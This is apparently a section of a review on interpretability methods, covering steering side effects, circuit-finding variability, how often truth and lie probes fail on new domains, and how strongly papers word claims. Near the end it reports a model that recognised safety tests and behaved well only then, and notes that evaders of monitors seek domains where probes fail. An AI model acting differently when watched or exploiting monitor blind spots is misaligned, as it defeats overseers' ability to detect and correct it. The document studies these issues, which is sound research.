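Most of these studies test whether a direction or feature finds or changes the concept it is named after. They would miss a feature that also changes other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, so that they could measure all four at once. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

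By the usual observational measures, the features looked well separated. Most were related to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then steered with the feature most strongly correlated with each value of a concept, such as past tense, and used probes on the last layer to see what else changed. Their measure of selectivity is

selectivity = |effect on the target| / sum of |effects on the other concepts|

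Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the kind of autoencoder and the training data. At 0.25, the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine values of the other concepts, so a typical side effect was about half the size of the intended one. A few features were much more selective than average.

If only the target had been measured, the steering would have looked successful, since it generally did increase the target. Observational tests of all four concepts also didn't reveal the side effects, which appeared only under intervention.

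Mueller and colleagues found almost no interaction between features, so interactions are unlikely to explain the side effects. The effect of steering two features together was nearly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Features whose effects add in this way can still each affect several concepts, just as two medicines can have the same side effect without interacting. The experiment used short artificial sentences and two small models, so it provides little evidence about how often steering has such side effects in practice. But side effects of this size in such a simple setting are a good reason to measure several concepts in other experiments.

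### The same prompts with different settings

Keeping the examples fixed doesn't guarantee a stable finding. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small, an older language model, for the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A circuit is a set of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. To find one, researchers must choose, among other things, how to ablate a connection and how to score the result. Mahale took the options from published work and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

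A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the task is carried out and how many components are involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, at 41 percent, was that many components carry out the task, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28 percent, was that a few components carry it out, mainly in the late layers.

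Some of this disagreement is only about circuit size, which the researcher partly controls. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, so the circuits were not arbitrary. But half of all pairs shared at most 4 percent of their connections.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models. On that task, agreeing on how to score a circuit reduced disagreement between analysts from 73 to 59 percent. Using the same prompts reduced it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

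## How often do findings fail to transfer?

Nobody has surveyed interpretability findings to count how many fail on new domains. The closest thing to a catalogue is *Modelpedia* (2026), which lists 1,026 findings about AI models that a language model extracted from papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025. Most of the 2025 findings each rest on a single dataset and a single model. *Modelpedia* records published claims without checking them, so we can't use it to estimate how many would hold in wider tests.

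Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, reviewed 16 papers on probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Thirteen tested their probes on unfamiliar data, and no two used the same combination of test datasets. In seven of the 13, the proposed method beat every baseline on the new data. However, none of those seven compared its method with both a simple probe on a middle layer and a baseline built from the model's output probabilities, so seven out of 13 is a poor estimate of how often transfer succeeds.

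Selective publication makes such counts harder to interpret. *Modelpedia* argues that the visible record reflects what was publishable rather than what researchers learned. Researchers who propose a new detector have a reason to report the datasets where it works, while those who challenge a famous result have a reason to report the datasets where it fails. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

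### What counts as a failure

Stacey and colleagues also trained over 2,000 probes of their own under common conditions. They scored each one by rejecting the answers it trusted least and measuring how correct the remaining answers were:

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_best − A_random)

Here A is the area under the curve of average correctness as more answers are rejected. The score is 1 for the best possible order of rejection, 0 for a random order, and negative if the probe does worse than chance.

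Their main results include seven types of probe, two models and four kinds of shift between training and test data. This gives 56 scores for short answers (two words on average) and 56 for long answers (about 38 words on average). The table shows the number of failures under each of two definitions.

| Definition of failure | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than chance | 14 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
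| No better than the probability the model gave its own answer | 56 of 56 | 14 of 56 |

The failure rate over all 112 scores is 34 percent by the first definition and 63 percent by the second. The second definition also makes short answers look harder than long ones, reversing the result from the first. The model's own probability predicts well whether a short answer is correct, with scores of 0.57 and 0.64 in the two models, so no probe beat it after a shift. It is useless for long answers, and most probes beat it there even though none scored above 0.12.

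How well a probe transfers also depends on how a correct answer is defined. On long answers to biomedical questions, a probe trained on GPT-5's verdicts scored 0.31 on unfamiliar data when GPT-5 also judged the test answers, but −0.11 when an automatic measure of factual consistency was used instead.

Failures did not increase steadily with the supposed distance between training and test data. For short answers, 1 of 14 scores was below chance when the probes had trained on nine other datasets. The count was 6 of 14 both after training on a single dataset from the same task and after training on several datasets from a different task. It was only 1 of 14 after training on one dataset from a different task, which was meant to be the hardest case. One possible reason is that the "same task" training set for trivia and science questions was a collection of medical questions, which may be further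 from trivia than the label suggests.

Averages can also hide near-total failures. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for a prompt's intent by holding out one of 29 datasets at a time. On the seven datasets where AUROC was available, the best type of probe averaged 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. But on one held-out dataset, all five types of probe classified fewer than 3 percent of examples correctly. A researcher could reasonably report either result as the outcome of the test.

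### A tally of 38 transfer scores

The next table sorts 38 scores from probes tested on data unlike their training data. Marks and Tegmark's scores are accuracies and the rest are AUROCs. Chance is 0.5 for both. One score of exactly 0.70 is in the 0.7 to 0.9 column.

| Source | Transfers counted | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rift* | Lies about three topics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
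| Marks and Tegmark, as reported by Garg | Four pairs of truth datasets, two models | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Baez and colleagues | Two forms of sycophancy, two models | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Four kinds of lie, two depths | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Four existing lie detectors, three tests | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 12 | 4 | 7 | 15 |

The failure rate for these transfers is 32 percent if failure means scoring below chance, 42 percent if it means scoring below 0.7, and 61 percent if it means scoring below 0.9.

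How a domain is defined changes the count about as much. *Rift*'s three topics share a single prompt template, so a reader who requires more than a change of topic would drop its six perfect scores, lowering the share of scores above 0.9 from 39 to 28 percent. A reader might also consider von Klinski and colleagues' test of truth against obedience a deliberate trap rather than a domain. Dropping its four scores, all below chance, would lower the share below chance from 32 to 24 percent. Keeping only the better of Moustafa and colleagues' two depths for each kind of lie would reduce their number of below-chance scores from four to one.

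The tally is a convenience sample, and it leaves out far more than it includes. It omits matrices published as figures, such as those in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* and Azizian and colleagues' study of seven question-answering tasks. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on detecting questions that lack necessary information, has matrices for six datasets and six models, with 180 off-diagonal entries in total, so it alone would outweigh everything in the table.

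Two other matrices left out of the count can be partly included. All 12 transfer scores for the best method in *TriLens* are above 0.79, and 6 of Al Zami and colleagues' 30 scores are below chance (0.5). Adding these 42 scores to the count gives 18 below chance out of 80, or a little over a fifth.

Cho and colleagues' results show how much the failure rate can depend on the choice of test dataset. In most models, the TruthfulQA probes that did worse than chance on HaluEval scored 0.51 to 0.76 on FEVER. If scoring below chance counts as failure, almost all the probes fail on HaluEval and none fail on FEVER.

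Other omitted studies are hard to classify as successes or failures. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), feed-forward components selected on one dataset beat chance on every other dataset, but generally did worse than components selected with only 30 labelled examples from the new dataset. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found good transfer between two sets of mathematics problems but no stable transfer from logic to mathematics.

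The 38 scores are also far from independent, because several come from the same probe or the same test, so we can't use the tally to estimate how likely the next probe is to fail. Still, transfer scores below chance turn up in several studies by different researchers, so anyone who plans to use a probe in a new domain should treat a reversed signal as an ordinary risk.

### How strongly papers word their claims

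A finding can also outrun its evidence in the way a paper describes it. Joshi and colleagues examined this in a pilot study of 50 papers, using a ladder with three rungs. A method is on the first rung if it only observes the model, as a probe does, and on the second if it intervenes, as steering does. The third rung requires evidence about what would have happened otherwise, or that a mechanism is necessary or unique. They placed the wording of each claim on the same ladder and computed

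gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

Suppose a probe predicts whether a noun is plural. The claim "plurality is decodable from layer 8" has a gap of 0, but the claim "the model encodes plurality" has a gap of 2, because "encodes" counts as a third-rung word.

Of 185 scored claims, 53.5 percent had a gap (95 percent interval 44 to 63 percent). Most of these gaps were one rung, typically because a paper intervened on some components and then called them "the circuit" for a task. Two-rung gaps occurred in 12.4 percent of all claims.

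Claude Opus 4.5 did the original annotation under human oversight, using a codebook and five worked examples to extract claims from each paper and assign them rungs. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84 percent needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims separately.

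The raters agreed moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording of the claims. The second score fell below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 percent according to DeepSeek V3 to 66 percent according to Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in only 41.9 percent when it repeated the work with a fixed prompt.

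That last figure is outside the published interval of 44 to 63 percent, which accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of annotator or procedure, so the real uncertainty is wider. The rate also depends on the coding rules. It fell to 47 percent when Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". How to classify "encodes" is also debatable, since their checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association only.

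Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. It measures what a reader could take the words to mean. For example, they count a paper that claims to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm as overstated, even though several groups have replicated its findings. Hedges such as "may encode" don't lower a claim's rung, although this affected few claims.

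The ladder also doesn't measure how broadly a claim applies. A paper that tests a probe on city statements and reports that truth is decodable in general could receive a gap of 0, because the verb in its claim matches its method. The audit notes that some papers generalise from a single distribution, but its headline rate doesn't measure how many do.

### Rerunning a study and testing it elsewhere

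Reproducing a study means rerunning the same experiment to see whether the result recurs, while testing its generality means changing the domain. A probe that has learned the wording of its training set can give perfectly reproducible results and still fail on every other dataset. A finding may also hold widely even though nobody can rerun the original code because a file is missing.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a project's report, reruns its code and fills in a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects and found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90 percent of them. They also found at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results don't support, in 80 percent.

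These figures don't mean that 90 percent of interpretability findings are irreproducible, because AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects and only the other ten came from published human research. A project also failed if it missed a single item in any of three evaluation runs. One of the reproducibility items was redundant code, on which MechEvalAgent and the human experts agreed only 30 to 40 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent overall.

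Some failures were more serious. In one project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms, and the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, a limit that was undisclosed. In another project, the report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance.

The test of generality is much weaker than a transfer matrix. A finding passes if the evaluator, in up to three attempts, can verify it on at least one example with a new model and at least one new data instance. If a finding held in half of all new cases and the attempts were independent, it would pass one run with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, and all three runs with probability 0.67. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee transfer to other models. All the generality failures they found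 were in the human-written projects, partly because that code was often tailored to a particular architecture.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a harder test in *Mechanist*. They gave their AI research system the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers but withheld the papers and code, so the system had to design its own experiments. Human experts rated its work at 87 percent for use of data, 83 percent for experimental design, 92 percent for execution and 87 percent for analysis. The general-purpose agent Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower.

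Those percentages measure how well the system did the experiments, not what share of the 16 claims held up. A run that contradicts the original paper can still score well if the system plausibly explains the discrepancy. When the system starts from the claim alone, it is likely to choose different examples from the original researchers, which brings reproduction closer to a test of generality. If it reproduces the result, the result no longer depends on one concept set. If it doesn't, someone still has to find out whether the claim was too broad or the new experiment was poor.

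## What evidence should a claim of generality rest on?

Nobody can test a probe in every domain, so a general claim is always an inference from tested domains to untested ones. Psychologists have the same problem when they test a few people on one task and then write about memory or anger in general. They have argued for decades about when this is justified, and much of what they say applies to interpretability.

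### Naming the domains

A claim needs to state which domains it covers, because otherwise nobody can tell what would count as evidence against it. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni contrasts fast generalizers, who assume that a result holds in all similar situations until someone shows otherwise, with slow generalizers, who assume that it holds only in situations very like the one tested and widen the claim as evidence comes in. After one experiment, a slow generalizer would write that a direction at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B separates true from false English sentences about where cities are, rather than that "models represent truth as a direction".

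Yarkoni thinks psychologists generalize much too fast. He endorses a proposal that most papers include a "Constraints on Generality" statement, a short passage defining the situations in which the researchers believe their finding holds.

Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, object that nobody can define every way of measuring a psychological concept, so there is no population to generalize to. Trott raises a similar problem for language models, since nobody knows what a representative sample of them would look like. It is no easier to define all the ways a model could deceive someone.

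The objection applies to very broad claims but not to narrower ones. A company could list the kinds of conversation its customer-service model had last month, draw 20 of them at random, and test a probe on each. The results would be evidence about the whole list. If no such list exists, researchers can still try to refute a broad claim by looking for a domain where it fails, as they did with negated statements. This is a good way to find out that a claim is false, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a probe, because they need to know how often the probe fails.

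### Clark's argument about words

In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates it with two possible titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but an experiment with six words may support only the first.

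Suppose the researchers tested 100 people on those six words. Testing 100 more would make them surer that the difference holds for other people, but not that it holds for other nouns. "Chair", "house" and "tree" all name things one can touch, for example, and the brain region might be responding to that. The usual statistical test treats the people as a sample from a population and the words as fixed, so its measure of uncertainty leaves out the variation between words. Clark argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about nouns in general have to treat the words as a sample too.

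Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments that sample both people and words. They found that tests which treat only the people or only the words as a sample can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Tests that correct for this are very conservative when the words hardly differ in their effects. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* notes that treating the materials as fixed is fine if the claim is only about those materials.

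Yarkoni extends the argument to everything else that researchers hold constant but intend to generalize over, such as the task, the instructions and the laboratory. The main example is "verbal overshadowing", in which people who describe a criminal's face are later worse at recognizing it. A replication with over 2,000 participants at 31 sites found the effect in one of two conditions, and its authors called it robust. Every site used the same video. Yarkoni reran the analysis, allowing the effect to vary between videos. Even when the assumed variation between videos was smaller than the measured variation between sites, the 95 percent interval for the effect included zero.

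Most tests of probes have the same design, with many statements and few domains. Suppose a probe transfers to five domains with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45, which average 0.77, and each test set has 1,000 examples. If we treat the domains as fixed, the only uncertainty comes from the choice of examples, and the 95 percent interval is about 0.76 to 0.78. If we treat them as a sample, the standard deviation between domains is 0.20, and the interval is

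0.77 ± 2.78 × 0.20/√5, or roughly 0.52 to 1

The narrow interval is correct for these five domains, but estimating the probe's average score across similar domains requires the wide one. Using more statements per domain would barely change the wide interval.

### How many domains are enough?

When a finding transfers to every domain tested, we can work out how often it might still fail elsewhere. Let f be the share of domains in the population where it fails. If researchers draw n domains independently and at random, the probability that it succeeds in all of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on f is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

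f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Domains tested, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Success in five out of five domains therefore can't rule out failure in nearly half of all domains, though it doesn't mean that the finding probably fails that often. A single failure in ten domains raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 26 percent to 39 percent.

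Few interpretability studies test enough domains to put a low upper bound on the rate at which a finding fails in new domains. *Latent Undertow* is one of the larger studies and held out each of 29 datasets in turn. If its probes had succeeded on all 29, the bound would have been about 10 percent, but they failed almost completely on at least one.

The bound also depends on what counts as success, so researchers need to set the pass mark before they see the scores. It also assumes that researchers sample domains at random, which hardly any do. They tend to pick domains with convenient labels, and these domains may resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the population. Three topics that share a prompt template count as three domains if the claim is about topics, but as only one if the probe might be detecting the template. With a convenience sample, the real failure rate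 can easily exceed the calculated bound.

A transfer matrix can make the evidence look stronger than it is. With five domains, it has 20 off-diagonal entries, but they are not independent, because each probe and each test set appears in four of them. Success in all 20 therefore does not justify the bound of 14 percent that 20 independent successes would. If one domain is unusual, for example, all four probes trained elsewhere may fail on it together.

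Suppose that a fifth of all domains are unusual in this way and that every other transfer works. Each entry then has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the 20 entries were independent, the probability of a perfect matrix would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. But the matrix is perfect whenever none of the five domains is unusual, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The matrix can still help show which domains resemble each other, but for estimating how often transfer fails in new domains, the sample size is closer to five than to 20.

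### Three kinds of causal claim

Even when a finding has been tested in enough domains, a paper can overstate it by presenting a probe's success as a claim about how the model works. In their audit of published claims, Joshi and colleagues used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, and they illustrate its three rungs with refusal.

The first level of evidence is association. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the layer computes refusal. Something in an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal.

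The second level of evidence is intervention. If changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses, researchers can claim that the intervention changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that they have found the only refusal mechanism, since changing other components might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

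The third rung, the counterfactual, is about a single case. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds, a researcher might ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. Counterfactuals are easy to confuse with ordinary interventions. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we replace its layer-5 activation with the one from "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes to "Rome", we have learned the effect of the replacement. To say what *would have* happened in the original run, we also need a model of what else stays the same when that activation changes. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present.

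Even a well-supported answer about the Eiffel Tower prompt doesn't extend to other prompts without further evidence, so researchers have to justify both a causal claim's rung on the ladder of causation and, separately, how widely the claim applies.

Joshi and colleagues also provide a checklist with seven items. Here it is for an invented study that trains a probe on city statements and concludes that "layer 12 computes whether a statement is true":

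1. *Quantity measured:* the probe's AUROC at layer 12 on new statements about cities.
2. *Rung of the method:* association.
3. *Rung of the claim:* counterfactual, because "computes" describes a mechanism.
4. *Does the method reach that rung?* No. The researchers have to add experiments or write "truth is decodable from layer 12".
5. *Alternatives not ruled out:* the probe may be reading how likely the text is.
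6. *Robustness:* whatever the researchers varied, such as the prompt template and the random seed.
7. *Scope:* affirmative English statements about cities, in this model, and nothing beyond.

Item 5 is probably the hardest to fill in. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same, when one of them is magnetized. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Negated statements similarly reveal the difference between truth and likelihood.

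The checklist is a good guide to choosing the verb in a claim but gives little help in deciding how widely the claim applies. Item 7 requires a scope, but the list doesn't specify how many domains, or which ones, would justify a wider scope. The sampling argument provides those criteria.

### Predicting where a finding will hold

A general claim can rest on theory as well as on sampling. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a reply to Yarkoni, argues that generality comes from a theory that explains what different cases have in common, and that collecting observations in new settings can't replace such a theory. This argument has some merit. The account of negation in which truth varies along two directions predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will reverse at layers where the polarity-dependent direction dominates.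 If that prediction holds in a new domain, we learn more than we would from another high score, because we also learn why the probe fails where it does.

Yarkoni agrees that precise predictions matter, and quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl on weather forecasting. A theory that predicts rain sometime in April earns little credit, but one that predicts how many millimeters will fall on each of five days deserves to be taken seriously. Researchers could similarly predict a probe's score in each new domain before testing it there.

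Causal inference has a formal version of this idea. An effect is transportable if researchers can justify applying it in a new setting, given how that setting differs from the old one. In the simplest case, the effect depends on one known factor, and the settings differ only in how common that factor is. Suppose that steering a model along a truth direction raises its rate of "true" answers by 40 percentage points on affirmative statements and by 10 on negated ones. The original test set was 80 percent affirmative, so the average effect was

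0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 points

A new domain is only 30 percent affirmative. The predicted effect there is

0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 points

Someone who expected the original 34 points would conclude that the direction had partly failed to transfer, although nothing about it had changed.

The calculation assumes that negation is the only relevant difference between the domains and that the original test included both kinds of statement. If the new domain is arithmetic, no reweighting of city statements will predict the effect. For most concepts, nobody yet knows which differences matter, and Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that their framework predicts failures in advance. For now, sampling more domains is usually more practical.

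### A proposed scale of wording

The scale below is a proposal, not an established standard. Each of its three levels also requires the evidence for the levels above it in the table.

| Wording | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "The concept is readable in these domains" | In each domain, a probe trained there does well on new examples. It beats a classifier that sees only the wording, and it beats probes trained on shuffled labels. |
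| "One direction transfers to held-out domains" | A fixed direction works in domains that played no part in deriving it or in choosing its layer and sign. It beats a wording classifier trained on the same source domains. The researchers report the worst score beside the average. |
| "The model uses this direction across domains" | Adding and removing the same direction changes the model's behaviour as predicted in at least two domains, one of them held out. Random directions of the same size have much less effect. |

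The first level allows for a different direction in every domain. It is also the positive control for the second level, since a failed transfer means little in a domain where a probe trained on that domain also fails.

At the second level, the worst score matters because an average can hide a reversed signal. The scale has no pass mark because the threshold should depend on the intended use.

The third level requires more than one domain because a model may use different directions in different domains. It requires removal as well as addition because adding a direction shows only that it can change the behaviour, not that the model normally relies on it. It also requires the evidence from the second level because steering can work with a direction that is a poor guide to the concept, as it did with the direction for likely text.

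In Joshi and colleagues' codebook, "the model uses" is a third-rung phrase, so even this evidence is one rung too low to support it. A stricter wording that is hard to misread would be "changing this direction changes the model's answers in these domains".

All three wordings cover only the domains the researchers tested. To extend any of them to a wider population of domains, they would need to say what that population is, how they drew their domains from it, and how high the failure rate could still be.

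### Grading an invented claim

Suppose a paper claims that "language models represent urgency as a single direction". The researchers derived the direction in one model from urgent and ordinary work emails and tested it in four other domains. All numbers in this example are invented AUROC scores.

| Test domain | Domain's own probe | Wording, same domain | Direction from emails | Wording, from emails |
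|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Support tickets | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Medical notes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| News headlines | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The researchers also added the direction while the model sorted support tickets, and the model gave more of them high priority. They did not try this in any other domain.

In all four domains, a probe detects urgency better than the wording alone would allow. This is good evidence for the first level, provided that probes with shuffled labels score near 0.5.

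At the second level, the evidence is mixed. The email direction clearly transfers to support tickets and medical notes. Its score on text messages is higher but is weaker evidence, because emails and messages share words such as "ASAP" and a wording classifier does nearly as well. On headlines, the direction is no better than chance, although a probe trained on headlines scores 0.90. Another direction may still work in all the domains.

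One steering test cannot establish the third level. The test on support tickets shows that adding the direction affects their priority, but the direction might make the model favour high priority for everything. Testing both urgent and ordinary tickets would show whether it does.

A defensible version of the claim would be: "In this model, urgency is readable in text messages, support tickets, medical notes and headlines. A direction derived from emails transfers to the first three but not to headlines. Its average AUROC across the four is 0.80 and its worst is 0.48. Part of its success on text messages may come from wording. Adding the direction makes the model mark more support tickets as high priority." Even if the four domains had been a random sample, one failure in four would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 75 percent.

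The new version is less exciting than the original but more useful to someone who wants to sort support tickets, and it includes a warning for anyone who works with headlines.

### Does a useful tool need to generalize?

Some researchers would say this standard is the wrong one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues that interpretability researchers should measure their progress on concrete tasks, and that a partial understanding of a model is often enough to be useful.

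Their main example is a safety test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The researchers could use it to expose a problem with the tests without establishing that it represents this awareness in every context.

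One can take the argument further than the team does. If a probe fails in a new domain, its users can collect examples from that domain and train another. This is often realistic, because in most of the domains where transferred lie detectors failed, probes trained on the domain itself were nearly perfect, and training a linear probe takes very little compute. A hospital that wants to flag doubtful answers about cardiology could train a probe on cardiology examples and would not need a universal truth direction.

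Retraining only works, however, if someone notices that the domain has changed and has labelled examples from it. A deployed model receives requests that nobody sampled, and a probe that fails on them still produces scores that look normal. Strategic deception is the hardest case, because researchers don't have reliable examples to train on. Someone trying to evade a monitor also has a strong incentive to look for domains where it fails.

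Google DeepMind accept part of this reply. They warn that a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. They recommend regularly asking what would happen on a different distribution. Their larger goal is to learn which methods will work on future models, so a successful test is useful to them only if its result generalizes.

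Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the test but fail at the real goal. Both sides cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features. Nanda's team had predicted that these would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Joshi and colleagues argue that the training data had not determined which features should generalize, and that a causal analysis makes such failures predictable. However, testing on unfamiliar data exposed this failure, which counts in the pragmatists' favour.

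The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because the pragmatic view is mainly about which research to do and the proposed scale is about how to describe the results. A researcher who builds a vector for one audit can report that it worked there without making any general claim. A company that runs a probe on all its traffic is relying on a general claim, even if no one has written it down. It should at least test the probe on kinds of conversation left out of the training data, since those are the closest available substitute for kinds that haven't come up yet.
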